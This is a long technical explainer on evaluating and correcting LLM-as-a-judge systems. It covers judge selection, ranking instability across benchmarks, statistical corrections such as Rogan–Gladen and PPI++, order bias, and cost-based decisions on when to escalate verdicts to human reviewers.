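In tests on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. In a task rating the fluency of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many were fluent. Selecting the judge by one common measure of forced-choice agreement would have led to GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, adding 28 percentage points to the error. Forced choices don't always mislead, since selecting by Cohen's kappa led to the right judge on another task.

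The main weakness of these experiments is that the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers therefore had to model the human response sets, and they tried a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. Their reasoning is sound, but it is uncertain how large the problem is with real raters.

The cheapest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain exactly when to use it. A team that has already collected forced choices can ask raters to give both a forced choice and a response set, meaning every option they find reasonable, on a small sample, then use those answers to correct the rest. In the experiments, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as having response sets for everything. But response sets take raters more thought, so they may cost more to collect.

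### When the systems are close in quality

A judge's measured accuracy depends as much on the mix of easy and hard items as on the labels. Suppose the invented judge's 100 test pairs include 80 in which one answer is clearly better and 20 close ones. If it gets 80% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones right, its overall accuracy is 75%. A team then uses the judge to compare two versions of the same chatbot, where 80% of the pairs are close. The judge's overall accuracy falls to 60%, even though its accuracy on each kind of pair hasn't changed.

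Developers spend much of their time comparing a system with a slightly modified version of it, but researchers usually validate judges on systems with a wide range of abilities, as Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Progress Illusion*. When Xu and colleagues looked only at systems of similar ability, every judge's correlation with human judgments was low.

A high overall correlation can hide this. For example, suppose a judge always ranks three strong chatbots above three weak ones but orders the chatbots within each group at random. Its ranking will still have an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct one, but it won't help a developer choose between two of the strong chatbots.

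Even a severely biased judge could put Brocai and Becker's school texts roughly in order, because in some pairs one text was clearly better. A team comparing two similar systems will have few such pairs.

Xu and colleagues also studied judges that compare every system with a single reference model. These judges ranked systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even when their overall correlation with people was high. One likely reason is that win rates all approach 100% when the reference is much weaker than the systems under test. Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, two systems that differ by half a point in strength might win 50% and 62% of comparisons against a reference close to their level. Against a reference four points weaker, they would win 98.2% and 98.9%. A test with 1,000 questions would easily detect the first difference but could miss the second. If a team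 keeps the same reference model for years, its judge may therefore gradually stop distinguishing between its newer systems.

### How rankings change between test sets

Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on all three public test sets, so their results show how well a judge's rank on one set predicts its rank on another. The table gives Cohen's kappa and rank for five of the judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa | MT-Bench rank | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench rank |
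|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 1st | 0.841 | 2nd |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 3rd | 0.545 | 13th |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 5th | 0.283 | 20th |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 8th | 0.309 | 18th |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 17th | 0.715 | 5th |

Llama 3.3 70B had the largest change. A team choosing a judge by MT-Bench ranking would have preferred it to MiniMax M2.7, which did far better on questions with objectively correct answers.

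Some of these changes in rank reflect very small differences in score. On MT-Bench, only 13.5 points of kappa separate the best judge from the worst, compared with 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Each judge's kappa on MT-Bench has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, and every judge from second place to fourteenth scores within that margin of Llama. Comparing judges on the same items is somewhat more precise than this suggests, but Llama's fifth place still shows little more than that it belongs to the large middle group. Its place near the bottom of JudgeBench is much more secure. Five judges finished near the bottom within 6 points of each other, far below Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.875.

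Norman and colleagues conclude that MT-Bench compresses meaningful differences between strong judges, which is true of differences in their ability to spot errors. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, so the MT-Bench scores showed almost none of the improvement from one model to the next.

But the judges may really be about equally good at predicting preferences. Human raters' agreement with each other on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 to 0.51, and most of the judges scored in that range. With labels this noisy, a better judge could not score much higher. A team that only wants to know which reply people prefer could reasonably ignore the JudgeBench ranking and choose the cheapest judge in the middle group.

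### When the language changes

All three of those test sets are in English. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested one small judge, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The method pairs a good answer with a deliberately damaged copy. The original should always be better, so the method needs no human raters.

KC took ten answers in each language and damaged each in five ways: cutting sentences from the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, and padding the answer with repeated sentences. Each kind of damage had a mild and a more severe version. This produced 100 pairs of original and damaged answers per language, and the judge compared each pair in both orders, giving 200 verdicts per language.

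| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines four measurements:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |d|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1)).

Consistency is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders. The difference in accuracy between the two orders is d, and v is the share of verdicts on padded answers in which the judge preferred the padded version. In Swahili, d was −0.08 and v was 0.175. The first bracket is 0.396 + 0.192 = 0.588 and the second is 0.936. The third is 1 because the penalty for favouring padding applies only when v exceeds one half. Multiplying the three brackets gives 0.550.

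KC proposes a minimum score of 0.65 for using a judge in production, and only Swahili falls below it. But KC sets the weights and the threshold by hand, so a score of 0.65 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, and the separate measurements are more useful than the combined score.

KC's comparison of the judge's behaviour in Swahili to flipping a coin is too harsh. If the judge declared no ties, the published figures mean that it was right in both orders on 40 of the 100 pairs, wrong in both on 8, and changed its verdict on 52. Coin flips would be right in both orders on about 25 pairs and wrong in both on about 25. By the same calculation, the judge got no English or Hindi pairs wrong in both orders. Keeping only consistent verdicts would therefore have removed every error in those two languages, but about one in six of the remaining Swahili verdicts would still have been wrong.

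These results come from one weak judge and ten source answers per language, and KC says the sample is too small for choosing between models. If the ten Swahili answers happened to be harder to compare, the score would have fallen for reasons unrelated to the language. The damage may also have differed between languages, because the tool finds names partly by looking for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. The experiment is a good reason to test a judge separately in each language, but it can't show how much worse judges in general are in Swahili.

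### What a local test must add

Public test sets are still useful. They are cheap to run, come with labels, and allow comparisons between judges that no single team could afford to make from scratch. Judges also rank similarly on some of them. The rank correlation, calculated from the kappas that Norman and colleagues published, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, compared with 0.51 between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. A public test set is therefore a good first screen if its labels record the kind of quality a team needs to judge. For example, a team that needs a judge for calculations can rule out Llama 3.3 70B from its JudgeBench result, without labelling any items itself.

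A judge's good result on public items is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the items may be easier than the team's own and the judge's developer may have trained the model on them. Sherburn keeps TasteVal's tasks private to prevent developers from training on them.

A local test should therefore use a random sample of the outputs the judge will grade, with extra pairs of outputs that are close in quality if the team will be comparing similar systems. The labels should record what the team cares about, such as correctness, customer preference or compliance with a policy. If the labels depend on opinion, at least two people should independently label some of the same items. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether a judge scored 75% because it is poor or because people disagree about the right verdicts. Raters also need a way to mark items that have more than one reasonable verdict.

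A team with few raters in a language can easily add test items in that language by damaging good answers, as KC did. But the resulting faults are mostly obvious, so a judge that does well on these items may still miss subtle ones.

The team should look at the results for each important group of items as well as the average, and this requires a larger sample. If 100 pairs cover four languages equally, each language has only 25 pairs. An accuracy of 75% in one language would then have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a good judge from one that is barely better than guessing.

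## How judge errors distort the scores an organisation reports

When an organisation says that "72% of our assistant's answers were correct", it often means only that a judge accepted 72% of them. The judge accepted some bad answers and rejected some good ones. If the organisation knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate how far the raw score is from the true one, and in which direction.

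### When the raw score is too high or too low

Let θ be the true share of good answers. Written with Youden's J, the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a judge accepts becomes

raw score = J × θ + (1 − specificity).

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its J is 0.6, so its raw score is 0.6θ + 0.3. A system with no good answers still scores 30%, and a perfect system scores only 90%. The raw score is right when θ is 75%, because the errors cancel: out of 100 answers, the judge wrongly rejects 7.5 of the 75 good ones and wrongly accepts 7.5 of the 25 bad ones. The raw score is too high below that point (a system with 20% good answers scores 42%) and too low above it (one with 95% scores 87%).

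For any judge, the turning point is

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

The lenient judge described earlier accepted 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, which puts its turning point at 95%. Its raw score is too high for any system whose true share of good outputs is below that, which includes almost any system.

### Correcting the score

Solving the first equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

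corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J.

For the judge with J = 0.6, a raw score of 72% corrects to 70%, 66% to 60%, and 42% to 20%. If the raw score is well below 30% or above 90%, the corrected score falls below 0% or above 100%, which is impossible and a sign that the judge's error rates on these answers differ from the ones in the formula.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of quality. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

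### Where the margin of error comes from

The corrected score is much less precise than the raw score, because people have to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the raw score, θ is now the corrected score, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The judge has graded n unlabelled answers. A separate calibration set, labelled by people, contains m₀ bad answers and m₁ good ones.

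- The first term is the ordinary sampling error in the raw score. It shrinks as the judge grades more answers.
- The second is the uncertainty about specificity. It matters most when many answers are bad, and only more labelled bad answers can reduce it.
- The third is the same for sensitivity, and matters most when many answers are good.
- Dividing by J² enlarges all three. At J = 0.6 the margin of error grows by a factor of 1.7, and at J = 0.2 by a factor of 5.

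Suppose the judge accepts 72% of 1,000 answers, and people label another 200, 140 as good and 60 as bad. The three terms are about 0.00020, 0.00032 and 0.00032. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.8 points, so the corrected score is 70%, plus or minus 9.4 points. An organisation that ignored the judge's errors would report 72%, plus or minus 2.8 points. Having the judge grade an unlimited number of extra answers would reduce the corrected score's margin only to 8.2 points, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the human labels.

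Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, make the whole interval narrower than 0.1, or 10 points. Most teams would need more, because the example's raw score of 30% corrects to zero, where the formula cuts the interval off and leaves only its upper half. Even for this example, their interval formula gives about 360 labels. A system with a corrected score of 60% needs about 570.

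They also suggest dividing the labels unevenly between good and bad answers. A team starts with a small pilot of perhaps ten of each, then labels more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For a weak system, that means labelling mostly bad answers. With this judge and a true score of 10%, labelling 151 bad answers and 49 good ones gives an interval about 18% shorter than labelling 100 of each.

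With too few labels, the correction can make the results worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced the human ranking in 86% of random splits of the data. After a correction based on a tenth of the data, that fell to 46%. When they used 40% of the data for calibration, the corrected scores reproduced the ranking in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw scores. For Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw scores never reproduced the human ranking, the correction helped even with the smaller calibration set.

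### Using the human labels more efficiently

A team with 200 labels from the system it is testing could also ignore the judge and report the share that people marked as good. In the example above, that gives a margin of 6.4 points, compared with 9.4 points for the corrected judge score. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the system's true score can't be too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

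Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one, and lists a growing number of applications to AI evaluation. The basic version takes the judge's score on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the difference between the judge's and people's scores on the labelled ones. If the judge accepts 72% of the unlabelled answers and 73% of the labelled ones, and people accept 69% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 72 − (73 − 69) = 68%.

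A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = people's score on labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human labels. In this example it is about 0.52, and the estimate is 69 + 0.52 × (72 − 73) = 68.5%. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the plain average of the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not fall back to this average, because it divides by J, which is also close to zero for such a judge.

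*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The proof requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under evaluation. The table shows why that condition matters, using a true score of 70% and a judge whose error rates stay the same throughout. The last column gives the average result if the team takes its labels from an older set in which only half the answers are good.

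| Method | Margin of error, labels from the same answers | Average estimate, labels from the older set |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 2.8 points, around 72% | 72% |
| Human labels alone | 6.4 points | 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.4 points | 70% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.2 points | 62% |
| PPI++ | 5.3 points | 56% |

Only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer from the older labelled set, because it uses the labels to measure the judge rather than the system. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulation and prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But PPI++ is better for a single system with fresh labels.

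In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a method for cases where labels are scarce. They estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also estimated separate rates for answers on which the judge was more and less confident.

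### How a shared correction can reverse a comparison

Teams are most tempted to reuse old labels when they compare several systems, because they can then measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every system. Suppose the judge with J = 0.6 gives two chatbots raw scores of 66% and 72%. The corrected scores are 60% and 70%, so the second chatbot appears to be 10 points better.

Now suppose the second chatbot's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is really 0.5. J for that chatbot is then 0.4, and its true score is (0.72 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 55%. The first chatbot is better by 5 percentage points.

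Bad answers make up 45% of the second chatbot's output, and the judge accepts an extra fifth of them, which adds 9 points to the raw score. The correction then divides by 0.6, which turns those 9 points into a 15-point error, so the corrected score is 70% instead of 55%.

When a judge has the same error rates on two systems, it shrinks the difference between their scores to a fraction J of its true size. Correcting both scores for those error rates therefore divides the raw difference by J. If the judge favours one system, the raw difference includes that bias, and the division enlarges it too. At J = 0.2, a bias of 9 points would become 45.

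Changing the method doesn't avoid this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed that PPI++ can use another system's labels without bias only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the table's example, a λ of 1/0.6 turns the 56% back into 70%. Prediction-powered inference normally protects against bias by labelling each system's own answers, so that the labels reflect how the judge treats that system.

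### The reversal on real exam questions

Fiedler first tested shared calibration in simulation, with a true gap of 5 points between two systems. In one set of runs, Fiedler held J at 0.3 for one system and raised it for the other. Once the two values differed by 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with separate labels stayed comparatively accurate.

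The second test used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. A judge read the reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration. The table gives the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians from resampling, so the differences don't always match exactly.

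| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

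Gemma was the better model, but the judge, Mistral Large, accepted only 74.6% of its correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's. The raw scores therefore put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction divided that gap by Qwen's J of 0.38, which widened it to about 33 points, with an interval far from zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Gemma behind, by 21.8 points.

Separate labels removed the false certainty, but Mistral Large's J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to use. PPI++ identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead, and much of the exaggeration came from how the questions were split. The published error rates imply that Gemma led by about 13 points on the calibration questions. When the judge is this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, which the answer key replaced here.

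Errors that affect both models equally distort a comparison less. On the law questions, Mistral Large scored both models at about 70% when their true scores were 33% and 31%. Because the errors were nearly the same size, the raw difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. A reader who saw only that difference could not have known that both scores were far too high.

### When one calibration set can serve several systems

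Lee and colleagues argue that a team can keep using an old calibration set when the quality of the outputs changes, while Fiedler warns against carrying it over from one model to another. They agree that the Rogan–Gladen correction is valid if the judge accepts good answers at the same rate in the calibration set and the new outputs, and if the same is true of bad answers. They disagree about how safely a team can assume this.

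Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. This is right when only the mix of good and bad answers changes, as when a support bot has a worse week because customers ask harder questions, but makes the same kinds of mistake as before. Their evidence doesn't show that the assumption holds between models, because their simulation of changing quality fixed the judge's error rates in advance, and their Chatbot Arena test took calibration and test items from the same pool. They acknowledge that length or style could affect the judge differently in different datasets, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers.

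Fiedler is right when a new model makes different kinds of mistake, or writes in a style that raises or lowers the judge's scores. The biology results show that this can happen between two ordinary models of similar accuracy. A team comparing models should therefore assume it needs labels from each one until it has evidence otherwise.

That evidence is hard to get. Fiedler proposes checking whether J differs between the systems, and the biology results clearly failed this check. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, when the models were level. J can also be identical while the error rates differ. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one system, and 0.8 for both on another. J is 0.6 for both systems. If the second system's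 true score is 70%, its raw score will be 62%, and correcting that with the first system's error rates gives 53%. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately between systems.

A judge's error rates can change with the prompt, even when the model being judged stays the same. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with different prompts. An automatic scorer counted how often the models made unsupported claims about these invented subjects. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect scorer, was 0.916 across all the prompts. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher when the user sounded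 certain than when the user neutrally asked the model to reconsider. A reference rater found a difference of only 2.3 points, which could have been chance.

The reference rater was another language model, so the 2.3-point figure may also be wrong. With only 48 replies per prompt, some of the spread in false-alarm rates could be due to chance. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in these rates would take about 292 labelled negatives for each prompt. Proving that a shared calibration set is safe therefore takes about as much labelling as building separate sets, though it may still be worthwhile if the team will reuse the shared set many times.

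In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a middle course between using one set of error rates for everything and collecting new labels for every model. Their method places a new model in a human ranking before any person has compared it with the others. It uses old data to learn how each judge responds to differences in quality and to visible features such as length and formatting. The method works if the judge responds to the new model in the same way and the new answers have features like those in the old data. It can't detect a judge's preference for one particular model if the features don't capture that preference. Zhou and colleagues also prove that extra judge verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the original human ranking.

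### Win rates and the advantage of going first

Answer order can distort a reported win rate in the same way. The invented pairwise judge from the earlier sections picks the answer shown first 59% of the time. If it compares two equally good systems and one is always shown first, that system will win 59% of comparisons and the other 41%.

Running both orders and averaging gives the correct 50% for equally good systems, but the win rate is still inaccurate when one system is better, because the judge still makes mistakes. This judge's J is 0.5, so it halves every lead over 50%. If one system should win 70% of comparisons, its balanced win rate will be 60%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is still needed to recover the 70%.

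In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how answer order affects real win rates. Four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, twice in each order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first than when they came second. This advantage was 1.23 times the median improvement claimed across 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling for order.

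The 8.6 points is the gap between the two orders, so a system always shown first would score about 4.3 points above its balanced win rate. The full 8.6 points applies when a team compares a result from one order with a result from the other. If two systems both go first against the same baseline, the average advantage cancels, but part of the advantage would remain because it varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that variation must be noise, given only 24 questions, but balancing the order removes the need to estimate how much of the advantage remains.

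Anand still found pairwise judging more reliable than scoring from 0 to 5, because the judges disagreed much less about which answer was better than about what score an answer deserved.

### Why more test items don't remove the error

Adding items reduces random error, because lucky and unlucky verdicts tend to cancel. A systematic error pushes every batch of items in the same direction, so the average settles on the wrong value. With 100 pairs, the invented judge gives the system shown first a win rate of 59% with a margin of about 10 points, which is compatible with the true 50%. With 10,000 pairs, the margin is 1 point, and the system appears clearly better. To remove the error, the team has to balance the order or measure the judge's mistakes against human labels.

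Balancing deals with answer order, but each judge may also favour particular systems for other reasons. In Anand's model of the error in a system's score, the variance from this favouritism is divided by the number of judges, and adding items doesn't reduce it. With one judge and balanced order, the smallest win-rate difference that a test could reliably detect was 19.1 points with 30 items, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. The published variances imply that it would never fall below about 9.2, however many items were added. A second judge lowered the figure for 805 items to 7.1. At the usual sizes of the public test sets, 37 of the 53 published improvements were too small to detect with one judge, and 27 were too small with two. These limits are rough because they come from only a dozen systems and four judges.

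Adding judges reduces the effect of a preference only if the judges differ on it. If they all favour longer answers, averaging their verdicts preserves the bias. In Anand's data on public test sets, length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variation in scores between systems. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the reliability of the scores from 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means perfectly repeatable, but raised their rank correlation with the expert ratings only from 0.60 to 0.71.

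## Deciding whether to rely on a judge

Whether to use a judge depends on its measured quality, but also on what happens after a verdict, how much harm a wrong one would do, and what the organisation would do without the judge. A judge that is right 75% of the time may be good enough to choose which of two draft emails an employee sees first, but far too poor to choose which dosing instructions a patient gets.

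### Five steps

1. Name the action that follows a verdict. A flag that adds an item to an analyst's queue is much less serious than one that blocks a message to a customer.
2. Price each kind of error. A ratio is enough, such as "releasing a bad answer is ten times as bad as blocking a good one".
3. List the realistic alternatives: human review, a simpler automatic check, or no check.
4. Test the judge on local cases, running pairwise comparisons in both orders.
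5. Choose full reliance, reliance with escalation, or no reliance. Escalation means sending the cases that the judge can't settle to a person.

The second and third steps can quickly show whether a judge is worth using. The lenient judge described earlier blocked 25 of 100 bad outputs and 36 of 900 good ones. It is better than no check only if releasing a bad output does more than 1.44 times as much harm as blocking a good one (36 / 25).

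Teams can easily overlook checks that are simpler than a language-model judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a source text. In text that was supposed to follow a source, the small model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it did little better than chance on summaries, which paraphrase their sources.

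### Working out the cost

The invented judge from the earlier sections picks the same answer in both orders on 70 of its 100 pairs, and 60 of those 70 verdicts (86%) are right. A team could act on these verdicts and send the other 30 pairs to people. Suppose people are right 95% of the time and each review costs 1 unit. Let E be the cost of a wrong verdict in the same units. We ignore the cost of the judge's own calls because it is so small.

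| Option | Wrong verdicts per 100 pairs | Reviews per 100 pairs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random order | 25 | 0 | 25E |
| Judge, with flipped pairs sent to people | 11.5 | 30 | 30 + 11.5E |
| People review every pair | 5 | 100 | 100 + 5E |

The judge alone is cheapest when an error costs less than about 2.2 times as much as a human review. Escalation is cheapest from there up to about 10.8 times, and full human review is cheapest above that. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) prices expert medical labelling at $500 an hour and five minutes per item, or about $42 a review. At that price, escalation is cheapest if a wrong verdict costs between roughly $93 and $449.

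Both thresholds come from the same rule. Sending a group of cases to people is worthwhile when the judge's error rate on that group exceeds the human error rate by more than 1/E. On the flipped pairs, a judge run once in random order is wrong half the time and people are wrong 5% of the time, so the gap is 45 points and the threshold for E is 1 / 0.45, or 2.2. On the stable pairs, the gap is 9.3 points, so the threshold is 10.8. The first threshold would be the same for any judge, because a flipped verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders. With a better judge, fewer pairs would go to people and the second threshold would be higher.

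The biggest omission from this calculation is that people are probably less accurate on the pairs sent to them. A judge tends to flip on close pairs, which are hard for people too. Suppose people are still right on 95% of all pairs, but on only 85% of the flipped ones. Escalation is then cheapest only when the error cost is between 2.9 and 7.4. If people do no better than chance on the flipped pairs, sending them those pairs wastes money at any error cost.

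The upper threshold is also very uncertain. With 10 errors in 70 stable pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be from 8% to 24%, which puts the threshold from about 34 down to 5. A team that considers one error as bad as around 10 reviews would need a larger test before it could choose between escalation and full review. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad and ignores delays. Reviewers who can see the judge's verdict may also just follow it.

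*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) proposes the same double check, but lets the team call a flipped pair a tie instead of sending it to a person. A tie requires no human review and works well in a ranking, but it doesn't help when the team has to choose one of the two replies to send to a customer.

Escalating flips doesn't catch the 10 pairs that the example judge gets wrong in both orders. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a risk score for verdicts from a panel of judges that needs no reference labels. The score combines signs that the preference is ambiguous, that individual judges don't fit the panel's pattern, and that small changes to the input alter the verdicts. Some verdicts had a high risk score even though the panel largely agreed, so a team that escalates only on disagreement would miss them.

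### Guaranteeing agreement on the verdicts a judge keeps

Judges can also decide what to escalate by their own confidence, if the team knows how much confidence is enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to set that threshold with a statistical guarantee. The team picks a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, α. The method then looks for a confidence threshold λ at which

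P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

The method needs a calibration set of human preferences. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the verdicts that pass, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before that limit rises above α. The guarantee can still fail if the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, but the team sets the maximum probability of failure in advance. Jung and colleagues used 10%.

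The example judge made 10 errors in 70 stable verdicts, so its observed agreement is 86%. But the upper limit on its error rate, from the same calculation, guarantees agreement of only about 79%.

The guarantee holds with any confidence measure, but a poor one leaves few cases for the judge to decide. Jung and colleagues found that the probability GPT-4 assigned to its own verdict greatly overstated how often people would agree with it. They got better results by simulating several raters. They showed the model a few examples of one person's preferences, repeated this for other people, and averaged the predictions. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 points to about 10.

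They also used the judges in sequence, starting with the small model Mistral 7B. A case went on to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4, only if the previous model wasn't confident enough. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the sequence judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4's confidence threshold was simply set at the lowest value that reached 85% on the calibration set, with no allowance for chance, it met the target in only 54% of splits.

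The guarantee assumes that the calibration set and the new cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested the method when the sources differed, calibrating on one group of chatbots and judging another, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but both groups answered the same kind of user request on the same site. The guarantee also covers only average agreement with people across all the verdicts the judge keeps. Agreement could be much lower in one language or on one topic, and the people may be wrong.

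Their results also support the worry about close pairs. On average, 82% of raters chose the majority answer on cases the judges declined, compared with 90% on cases the judges kept. A team that escalates such cases to a single reviewer gets a less dependable opinion than it would expect from its overall human accuracy.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge could replace one of an organisation's human raters. The test needs at least three raters, who should all label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.

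The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether that rater or the judge agrees better with the remaining raters. Let ρ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and ρ(rater) the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if the data show, with statistical significance, that

ρ(judge) > ρ(rater) − ε.

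The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

A pass therefore means that the judge is not too much worse than a typical rater, and the allowance, ε, can be large. Suppose the invented judge is compared with three raters who are each right 95% of the time, and all their errors are independent. ρ(rater) then exceeds ρ(judge) by about 18 points. With ε at 0.2, the judge would probably fail on 100 items, because that is too few to show that the gap is below 20 points. With several thousand items it would probably pass, although it is wrong five times as often as the people it would replace.

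The allowance plays nearly the same role as 1/E in the cost sum, so an ε of 0.2 suits work in which an error costs about as much as five reviews. The suggested values can be too large for expert work. Experts are expensive, which argues for a larger allowance, but mistakes in their work are often the most costly, which argues for a smaller one. Calderon and colleagues list the cost of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value. It should usually be the main reason, because their results depend heavily on ε. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

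Their test needs the same raters to label every item, which crowdsourced data often can't provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly samples items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the judge passes if the data show that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. In simulations with 200 items and known answers, the test accepted 98% of judges that were better than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

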